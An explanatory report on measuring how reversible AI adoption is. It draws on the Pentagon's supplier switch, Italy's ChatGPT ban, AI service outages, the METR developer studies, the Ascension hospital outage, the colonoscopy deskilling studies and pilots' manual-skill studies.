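Supplier 2 could take all of supplier 1's customers by charging less than *p*₁ − *S*₁, but its existing customers would then pay that lower price too. Shy assumes that supplier 1 charges the highest price at which this undercutting would not increase supplier 2's profit. Supplier 2 therefore earns the same from its present customers as it would from selling to everyone at *p*₁ − *S*₁.

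For example, suppose supplier 1 has 75 customers who pay $30 a month and supplier 2 has 25 who pay $24. Supplier 2 earns 25 × $24, or $600. It would earn the same amount by serving all 100 customers at $6 each. The cost of leaving supplier 1 is therefore $30 − $6, or $24. The same calculation in the other direction gives only $1.50 as the cost of leaving supplier 2.

Customers can't easily game this estimate, because they don't report any of the data themselves. But the formula assumes that prices have settled, that the products are equally good and that serving another customer costs nothing. AI suppliers change their prices and models often. Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". If both suppliers in the example halved their prices, the estimated cost of leaving supplier 1 would fall from $24 to $12, although its customers would have just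 as many workflows to rebuild.

Differences in quality also distort the estimate. If supplier 1's model is worth $6 a month more to every customer, $6 of the $24 is the value of a better product and only $18 is the cost of switching. A new release from supplier 2 could eliminate that advantage within weeks. The assumption about costs also fails, because AI companies pay for computing power whenever a customer uses a model.

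The formula works worst for a customer with a single supplier. Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. If supplier 2 has no customers, *n*₂ is zero and the formula gives *S*₁ = *p*₁, so the estimated switching cost equals the product's price no matter how long switching would take.

### The work stayed with AI

Michael saw the episode as a lesson about relying on one supplier. In Fortune (2026), he recalled warning Hegseth that the Pentagon was potentially very dependent on a software provider "without another alternative". His remedy was to use several models, which makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on AI.

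The published accounts describe very little work going back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some tasks by hand, such as querying large datasets with Microsoft Excel. Most of the other work went to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. AI use at the Pentagon continued to spread. One official told Vincent that staff had to run any piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

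Returning the work to people would be a far larger undertaking than switching suppliers. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the Iran war, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. To estimate how long the return would take, the Pentagon would need to know how many of those targets its analysts could assess without AI, and how long it would take to train more analysts. The 220-day figure measures neither, because an organisation could switch suppliers quickly even if none of its staff could do the work themselves.

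Being able to switch suppliers easily may even make it harder to return the work to people. If a manager knows that another supplier can take over within a week, paying staff to stay in practice looks wasteful. That saving is safe only if the suppliers don't all become unavailable or unacceptable at the same time, which could happen if rivals adopt similar rules. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's terms but then added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

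An organisation should therefore report a separate time to revert for each target and never average them. After a real reversal, it should also record how much of the work went to another AI, how much to people and how much stopped. The only evidence about human work at the Pentagon comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and the published accounts don't give the number of staff who did this or compare their results with Claude's.

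## Output when AI suddenly becomes unavailable: Italy's ChatGPT ban and service outages

The Pentagon's users had months of notice, and some of them spent it waiting for a settlement. An outage comes without notice, so managers can't choose a quiet day for it or put their best staff on duty, as they could before a planned exercise. An organisation that already records its output can compare the periods before, during and after the outage.

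Output also changes for other reasons, such as holidays, so researchers look for a comparison group that kept its AI and subtract that group's change:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

### Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023, about four months after its release, and lifted the ban in late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users with about 6,400 users in Austria and France on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

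The main measure was whether a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.0 percentage point in Italy over the first two working days of the ban, while it rose by 0.2 points in the other two countries. The effect was therefore a fall of 1.2 points, half the usual daily chance of 2.4%.

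That 50% estimate is imprecise because releases are rare, and its margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of roughly 90%. Broader counts of activity showed no significant change, and neither did users without an affiliation. By the third working day, releases were no longer significantly lower. Italians also searched much more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and made more use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time getting round the ban. If so, output recovered because developers regained access to ChatGPT, and the recovery is not evidence that they could manage without it.

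A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced these results with an analysis of over 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days. It found no significant overall change in output. The chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by about a third, mainly among experienced users. Less experienced users did slightly more work, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in early 2023 often gave beginners faulty code.

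Four days is a short time in software development, where work can take weeks to design, write and test. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, therefore followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and requests to merge code, by 6.4%, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, ChatGPT's productivity benefits went mainly to novices, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that beginners did better without it. The longer window is probably the better guide to a lasting withdrawal, but it also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country and not the others.

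Both estimates average over all developers in the country, including those who never used ChatGPT. If only a fifth of them had used it, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 32% among users. A study of Italian financial analysts, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), partly addresses this by identifying likely users from signs of AI use in their earlier reports. The ban made forecasts less accurate, and some of its negative effects were larger among these likely users.

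The Italian results are now mainly of historical interest. The ban removed one chatbot but left GitHub Copilot, a specialist coding assistant, available. The developers had also worked without ChatGPT only months earlier, leaving little time for them to lose the skills to work without it.

### Outages in share trading and coding

Service outages are much shorter than the Italian ban, but there are more of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that US share trading fell significantly across eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from their university give different figures for the fall. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, gives roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, gives roughly 6%.

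Trading began to fall only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news. But trading less doesn't necessarily mean investing worse, and an investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to return may still be able to read a company report without it.

Newer evidence on coding tools comes from *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), which built a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services. It combined this with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain that shows both when a trader installs a new trading program and when that program trades. During an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell to an estimated 67% of normal. It was still 66% two days later, then rose to 123% on the third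 day. Wu's explanation is that an outage delays programs both in final testing and at earlier stages, and they then come out together.

The programs already running kept trading at their normal rate. A firm that uses AI to write its software might therefore see no change in sales or service during an outage, because the software it already has still works. It would have to track new work, such as repairs and updates, to detect its dependence on AI.

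### Developers who would not work without AI

When the research organisation METR tried to repeat an experiment on AI and productivity, it found that some developers now avoid working without AI when they have the choice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, which randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks listed by 16 developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

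METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, though both margins of error include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

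One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight ordinary ones that each take 3 hours with AI and 4 without.

| Tasks submitted | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Increase without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 24 | 32 | 33% |
| All ten | 28 | 72 | 157% |

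If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the employer will underestimate the effect of withdrawing AI, expecting hours to rise by a third when they would rise to more than two and a half times their current level. METR believes that selection affected only a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but a few tasks can dominate the total if AI saves enough time on each. Any test of unaided performance has this problem if staff choose what they are tested on.

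An organisation could measure refusal separately by drawing tasks at random from its real work, asking staff to do them without AI, and recording the share that they decline or abandon. This would capture people and tasks that an ordinary skills test misses. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, so it doesn't measure how much work people would refuse.

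People who refuse to work without AI may still be able to do so. The developer who dreads a 20-hour task can presumably finish it. METR also thinks that cutting its pay rate from $150 an hour to $50 contributed to the refusals. An employer could separate reluctance from inability by offering a random half of its staff a bonus for unaided work. If refusals disappear among those offered the bonus, the cost of a real reversal might include higher pay.

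A refusal rate is easy to manipulate. A manager can order everyone to take the test, and the rate will drop to zero while some staff secretly use AI on their phones. No one has shown that a high refusal rate predicts a slow or expensive reversal, either.

### Six weeks on paper

On 8 May 2024, a ransomware attack locked staff at Ascension, a US group of 140 hospitals, out of electronic health records, some telephones and the systems for ordering tests and medicines. Ascension restored the records after 37 days, on 14 June, and the remaining systems by 20 June, according to Healthcare Dive (2024). The lost systems stored and passed on information and were not AI. Doctors and nurses still made the clinical decisions, so the case provides evidence about fallbacks but little about skill decay.

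The Star's *Fallout from cyberattack at Ascension Hospitals persists, causing delays in patient care* (2024) reports that two weeks after the cyberattack, patients were waiting for hours in emergency rooms while staff improvised ways to pass on laboratory and scan results. Clinicians gave more serious accounts in KFF Health News' *Experts*. A doctor in Detroit said a patient was given another patient's narcotic after a paperwork mix-up and needed a ventilator. A nurse in Michigan said a woman died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. The reporters could not check these accounts against medical records, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them.

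Ascension said its care teams had training for such disruptions, but Marvin Ruckle, a nurse with two decades in the same unit, said he had none for this one. John Clark, a pharmacy manager at another health system, said most hospitals' emergency plans for long outages assume one to three days. Hannah Neprash, a health economist, said weeks without records are not uncommon. She told WPR that her team had looked at nearly 400 ransomware attacks in health care.

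Lisa Watson, an intensive care nurse, had used paper records for about half her career, but she said working on paper after the attack was nothing like it had been before. The hospital once had quick ways to get paper orders to other departments, but "those have all gone away". She nearly gave a critically ill patient the wrong medicine because she could not scan it.

Watson would probably have passed a test of paper charting. Unlike AccComp's accountants, who had lost their skill, she had lost only the arrangements that supported hers, such as forms and people to carry them. Testing one nurse on one chart would miss that loss. A test in which a whole ward sends an order to the pharmacy and gets the right medicine back would be more likely to detect it.

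### Calculating the gap

Three figures describe an interruption. Let *y* be the output on a given day and *n* the output expected that day without the interruption.

- Depth is the largest daily value of 1 − *y*/*n*.
- Recovery time is the number of days until output returns to a stated fraction of *n* and stays there.
- The area under the gap is the sum of 1 − *y*/*n* over all the days, which gives the loss in days of normal output.

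Wu's estimates for an eight-hour outage are simple enough to work through by hand:

| Day | Accounts releasing new programs, *y*/*n* | Gap, 1 − *y*/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Total | 3.38 | 0.62 |

Output fell 34% below normal at its lowest point (the depth) and was back above normal on day 3. The total loss (the area) was 0.62 of a normal day's output. Stopping the count before the rebound would have given 0.85, so the choice of end date changes the loss by more than a quarter. These estimates are uncertain. Wu's own estimate for the four days together is a fall of 15.3%, with an uncertainty range of 0.1% to 30.6%.

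Ascension's figures are coarser. Patient volumes in May and June were 8% to 12% below the previous year's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ascension's spring ransomware attack stunts FY24 financial recovery*. That is a loss of 4.9 to 7.3 days of normal volume over the 61 days. If the whole shortfall fell within the 43 days from the attack to full restoration, volume in that period was about 11% to 17% lower on average. These estimates may be too low, because discharges had been growing by 2% or more before the attack and a comparison with the previous year leaves out that growth.

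Recovery time depends on how recovery is defined. HealthLeaders reports that Ascension's volumes from July to September were within 1.5% of the previous year's. That would count as a recovery if a 2% shortfall were acceptable, but might not if the limit were 1%. In its report on that quarter, Ascension still described its recovery as unfinished.

Ascension (2024) reported a recurring operating loss of $79 million for the ten months before May, and HealthLeaders puts the loss for the quarter of the attack at $1.4 billion. Late billing and repair costs contributed to that loss, so it greatly exaggerates how much care patients missed. Patient volume understates the disruption to care, because a patient who received the wrong drug counts the same as one who received the right drug.

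### The limits of outage data

An organisation could calculate these figures every time its AI supplier fails, which happens often. Wu counts 175 disruptions of OpenAI's developer services lasting between one hour and 24 hours from January 2025 to October 2026, or about eight a month. The organisation doesn't choose the dates, which removes one way to game the result. It can still leave outages with unfavourable results out of the average, or stop counting on the day output rebounds.

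People who expect an AI service back within hours may sensibly do something else until it returns, so their output during a short outage doesn't show how they would perform if it never came back. Others switch to a competing AI. Cheng told Lee that big financial institutions now use several such tools, and Wu's blockchain records cannot show which traders switched. An organisation that automatically reroutes its work to a second supplier will record almost no disruption. It should log what people used during each outage and score only the work they did without AI.

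A short recovery time can be misleading in the same way. Developers in Italy probably got round the ban, the share traders and programmers got their service back, and Ascension repaired its computers. There is no evidence in any of these cases that output recovered because people had learned to work without the missing system. The recovery time therefore reflects workarounds and repairs more than time to revert to people.

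Output can also fall when AI becomes unavailable even if workers have lost no ability. If the AI failed at the claims office, the depth would be 93% even with ten fully skilled clerks. The depth would also grow from year to year if the office kept giving the AI more claims. Some workers may even gain ability from AI. Wu cites research in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

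## Doctors working without AI again: the Polish colonoscopy study

An outage can show how far output falls without AI, but it rarely shows whether people have become worse at the work. That requires a record of how well they worked before the AI arrived, which colonoscopy clinics often have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths, mainly adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

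AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the camera's picture and mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well experienced doctors performed without such a system after they had started using one.

### Before and after the AI arrived

Four Polish centres installed the system between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. It then switched on or off according to the date, so doctors could not choose when to use it. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months or so before installation with those in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation to let the doctors get used to the system. They also left out any doctor who had not worked in both periods. The remaining 19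 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

| Period | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or six fewer patients in every 100. Relative to the starting rate, it is a fall of 21% (6.0 / 28.4). If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors now missed about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found an adenoma.

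The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups in patients' age, sex and alarming symptoms, and for each doctor's usual detection rate. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.53 to 0.89. Applied to the starting rate of 28.4%, this gives a new rate of about 21.5%, slightly worse than the unadjusted figure. The fall in the detection rate is smaller than the 31% fall in the odds because odds and rates are different measures.

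The fall was much steeper among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been only about 2 points, so these five doctors account for roughly two-thirds of it. The reason for the difference between the women and the men is unclear, and with so few doctors it may be a coincidence.

### Other explanations for the fall

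Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since it would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But chance could have made the fall look much bigger or smaller than it was. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an ordinary period to follow an unusually good one. Rates also fell at the weaker centres, though, where regression to the mean alone should have raised them.

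A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have them less often. The researchers could adjust for sex and age, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some difference between the groups probably remains. She adds that the study does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

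The results with AI switched on strengthen this suspicion. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made doctors worse on the days without it. The gap between the days with and without AI in Poland was only 2.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

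In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised workload as a possible explanation for the lower detection rate. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. But these figures exclude the screening examinations that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

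Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise spotting growths less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong.

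The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or were making less effort, and the difference greatly affects how reversible the deployment is. Doctors who look less carefully because they expect the AI back soon may look carefully again once it is gone for good, but doctors who have lost the skill would need retraining.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also pointed to similar findings about pilots' manual flying. Some press coverage was less careful. For example, Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, writes that the study shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities.

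### Two studies that found no loss

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a real reversion. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before AI, 31.5% with AI and 30.0% after the AI was removed.

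Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in the Polish study may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and fading once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is a better guide to the effects of an outage, and the Norwegian result is a better guide to the effects of a lasting withdrawal.

But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss. The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, and the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The seven less experienced doctors were still learning, so two years of extra practice may have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of them performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which account for much of what AI helps doctors find, so the trial could have missed a decline in detecting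 them.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, compared 4,712 examinations at one Japanese hospital between 2021 and 2023. The hospital had put AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without it, as the Polish doctors had. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. This counts against the idea that alternating is enough to cause a fall. An otherwise favourable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the study covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

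The three studies don't settle whether experienced doctors lose skill by using AI. The Polish doctors probably did worse without AI than they had before they started using it, but different patients or less effort may explain part of the decline, and neither follow-up found the same decline.

### Skills that people never acquired

All 19 Polish doctors had learned their skill long before the AI arrived. People who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and two randomised experiments provide evidence of this. Random assignment of AI use makes these experiments more reliable about cause than the Polish study, although they lasted hours rather than months.

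Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who practised with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than pupils who practised alone, but scored 17% lower on a later test without it. A third group, whose version gave hints but withheld answers, solved 127% more practice problems than pupils who practised alone and did no better or worse than them on the test.

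A manager who saw only the practice results would have thought the third group was far ahead. Asking the pupils would not have helped much, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Lenharo describes a similar experiment that Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran at Anthropic with 52 software engineers. All of them did a basic coding task and could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points is 25% in relative terms, which is larger than the 17% gap between the pupils. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill they would need to check an AI's work.

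Neither experiment measured the loss of a skill. The pupils were studying new material. The engineers were learning a programming library, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The people who used AI did worse than those who didn't, but they may still have known more than when they started.

Learning with AI does not always have this effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six newly trained doctors in Kraków over their first 1,000 colonoscopies each without AI. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on each inspection, and Orzeszko and colleagues suspect that frequent alerts in training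 taught them to be thorough. With three doctors in each group and no random assignment, the difference may come from the individual doctors rather than their training.

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its staff do. Suppose a clinic has ten doctors who, without AI, each find adenomas in 28% of patients. Every year one retires, and the replacement, who trained with AI, finds them in only 22% without it. The clinic's unaided rate falls by 0.6 points a year and reaches 25% after five years. As with the AccComp accountants who had never learned the manual work, comparing each doctor's results with their own earlier ones would show no decline. The Polish study could not have detected this decline, because it excluded anyone who had not worked in both periods. A yearly test should therefore report separate results for people who learned the work before the AI arrived and those who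 learned it afterwards.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is a good argument for letting a skill go if the technology that replaced it will stay available, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to give that technology up.

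### What the detection rate leaves out

Unaided performance has a major advantage over the other candidate measures because it comes from people doing the real work without AI. But whether a score is good enough depends on the standard. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a recommended minimum detection rate of 25%, which the Polish doctors met before AI was introduced but not afterwards. They fell short of the American target of 35%, which Zhou mentions, in both periods.

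Like the skill test at the claims office, the detection rate doesn't measure volume. A clinic using it to judge reversibility would also have to record the time per examination and the number of patients waiting.

Small samples are another problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic needs about 820 examinations in each of the two periods being compared. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before AI, so a single doctor would need about five years to reach 820. Yearly tracking is therefore realistic for a group of clinics but not for an individual doctor.

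A decline in detecting rare cases is even harder to measure. Doctors found cancer in about 1% of the Polish examinations, with six cases before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. Detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate would take about 35,000 examinations in each period. For the most serious cases, an organisation would have to use simulations or planted errors, because ordinary records would not reveal a decline in time.

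The detection rate can rise while results get worse on the cases that matter most. Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in more than twice as many patients without AI as with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that doctors are unlikely to need AI to find growths averaging 2 cm across. The reply is plausible, but a clinic that recorded only the detection rate would not have seen the difference in cancers.

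### Raising the score without better doctors

The easiest way to game the rate is to choose the patients. About half of the patients in the Polish data were 60 or over, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of them, compared with 14.8% of younger patients. If a clinic scheduled older patients for the days without AI so that they made up 80% of patients on those days, its unaided rate would rise from 25.7% to about 31.4% without doctors looking any harder. That rise is nearly as large as the fall that Budzyń and colleagues found. Adjusting for age would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal that a clinic had selected patients by something it doesn't record.

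The choice of which doctors to test can also make a decline look smaller. One Polish centre's detection rate fell from 39.7% before AI to 27.6% afterwards, the largest fall of the four centres. Its later rate was still close to 28.4%, the average for all four centres before AI. A hospital group that tested only its best centre after AI arrived could compare the result with that earlier average and report almost no decline.

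The measure's definition also makes it possible to game. An examination counts once the doctor finds one adenoma, so finding four more does not raise the doctor's score. In Norway, doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye against an instrument, so rounding 4 mm up to 5 mm would improve the score.

The Polish trial's automatic switching prevents some of this, since neither doctors nor managers chose which days would be without AI. It works only while some examinations still take place without AI. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the US Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy the devices for all its facilities after a trial in which detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at sites that received them. If its doctors use them every time, it will no longer have a record of how often they detect adenomas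 unaided. Switching the AI off for a random 1% of its 240,000 colonoscopies a year would provide 2,400 unaided results, enough to detect a fall of about 4 percentage points from one year to the next. If the trial's estimate is right, doctors would also miss adenomas in about 100 patients a year that they would have found with the AI.

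## Decades of unaided skill checks: airline pilots and reactor operators

The colonoscopy studies follow doctors for a few months or, at most, a few years. Airlines and nuclear power plants have faced the same problem for much longer, because automatic controls took over routine work there decades ago. The US rule on how recently an airline pilot must have flown goes back to at least 1978, and the rule for reactor operators to 1987. Researchers have also tested pilots directly by switching off the automation in a flight simulator.

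### Flying a 747 without its computers

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. To test control of the aircraft, the researchers took away the autopilot, which moves the controls, and then also the flight director, which shows the pilot what movements to make. To test navigation, they took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, so the pilots had to use radio beacons and charts. Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three such faults.

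The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well. While approaching the airport area without autopilot or flight director, they strayed from the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, from the altitude in 5 and from the speed in 7. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way even sometimes. Removing more automation did not always make the flying worse. When pilots had to break off a landing, they missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on and in only 2 of 32 with it off.

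Navigation went much worse, and only one pilot completed it without a significant error.

| Navigation task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Breaking off the landing at the right point | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

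Nearly all of them could still work the old equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next, which the computer normally tracks for them. AccComp's accountants had missed a step for much the same reason.

The pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument was behaving oddly, but many didn't work out what to do. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 flew on until the control column shook to warn of a stall, and half of them set off that warning at least four times. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

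The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew with less automation, so it can't measure how much skill they lost. The researchers infer the loss from the pilots' early training, which nearly always covered these tasks. The pilots were volunteers, which may make the results look better than they should, but the researchers also told the copilot to stay silent about problems a real copilot would point out, which made the test harder than most flights.

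About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, accounting for about 30% of the differences between pilots). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following what the computer was doing. This gives some support to treating the loss of such habits as a warning sign, as the study of AccComp proposed. However, only 16 pilots took part, and nobody measured how closely they monitored the computer at work.

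### Recent practice and long experience

At a large airline, short-haul pilots may land several times a week, while long-haul pilots spend most of their hours cruising on autopilot. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. They compared the pilots by type of flying (short-haul or long-haul) and rank (captain or first officer). Long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and type of flying predicted accuracy better than any other factor they examined. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice mattered more than total flying hours or time since flight school.

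*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues) gives more detail on the two extremes. The two papers may share some pilots, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
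| Outside licensing limits in the test | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times the first officers' experience but did clearly worse. The failure counts are too small to prove much, because chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time. But the captains' typical sideways error was two and a half times that of the first officers, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. An organisation that records only passes and failures loses the size of the error, which is more informative.

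These two groups also differ in age and rank. The four-group design accounts for rank, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still fly different aircraft, and in the smaller study the long-haul type weighed over four times as much as the short-haul type. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that the two types respond at similar rates and that the heavier one may even be steadier in gusts. Practice is therefore probably the main cause, though a trial that gave some long-haul pilots extra manual flying would test this better.

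Different standards may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that manual control lasts well. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the instrument's needle reached the end of its scale, while the licensing limit in the other study was one mark from the centre. A pilot could easily pass by the first standard and fail by the second. An organisation reporting that its staff "still have the skill" has to say how accurate they must be.

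Pilots are poor judges of their own manual flying skills. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots had rated their skills higher than their performance warranted.

### How fast skills fade

In a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. Their control of the aircraft had barely declined, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. A 1998 review cited by Gan and Gan found the same pattern across many kinds of work, with skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy fading faster than skill at physical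 ones.

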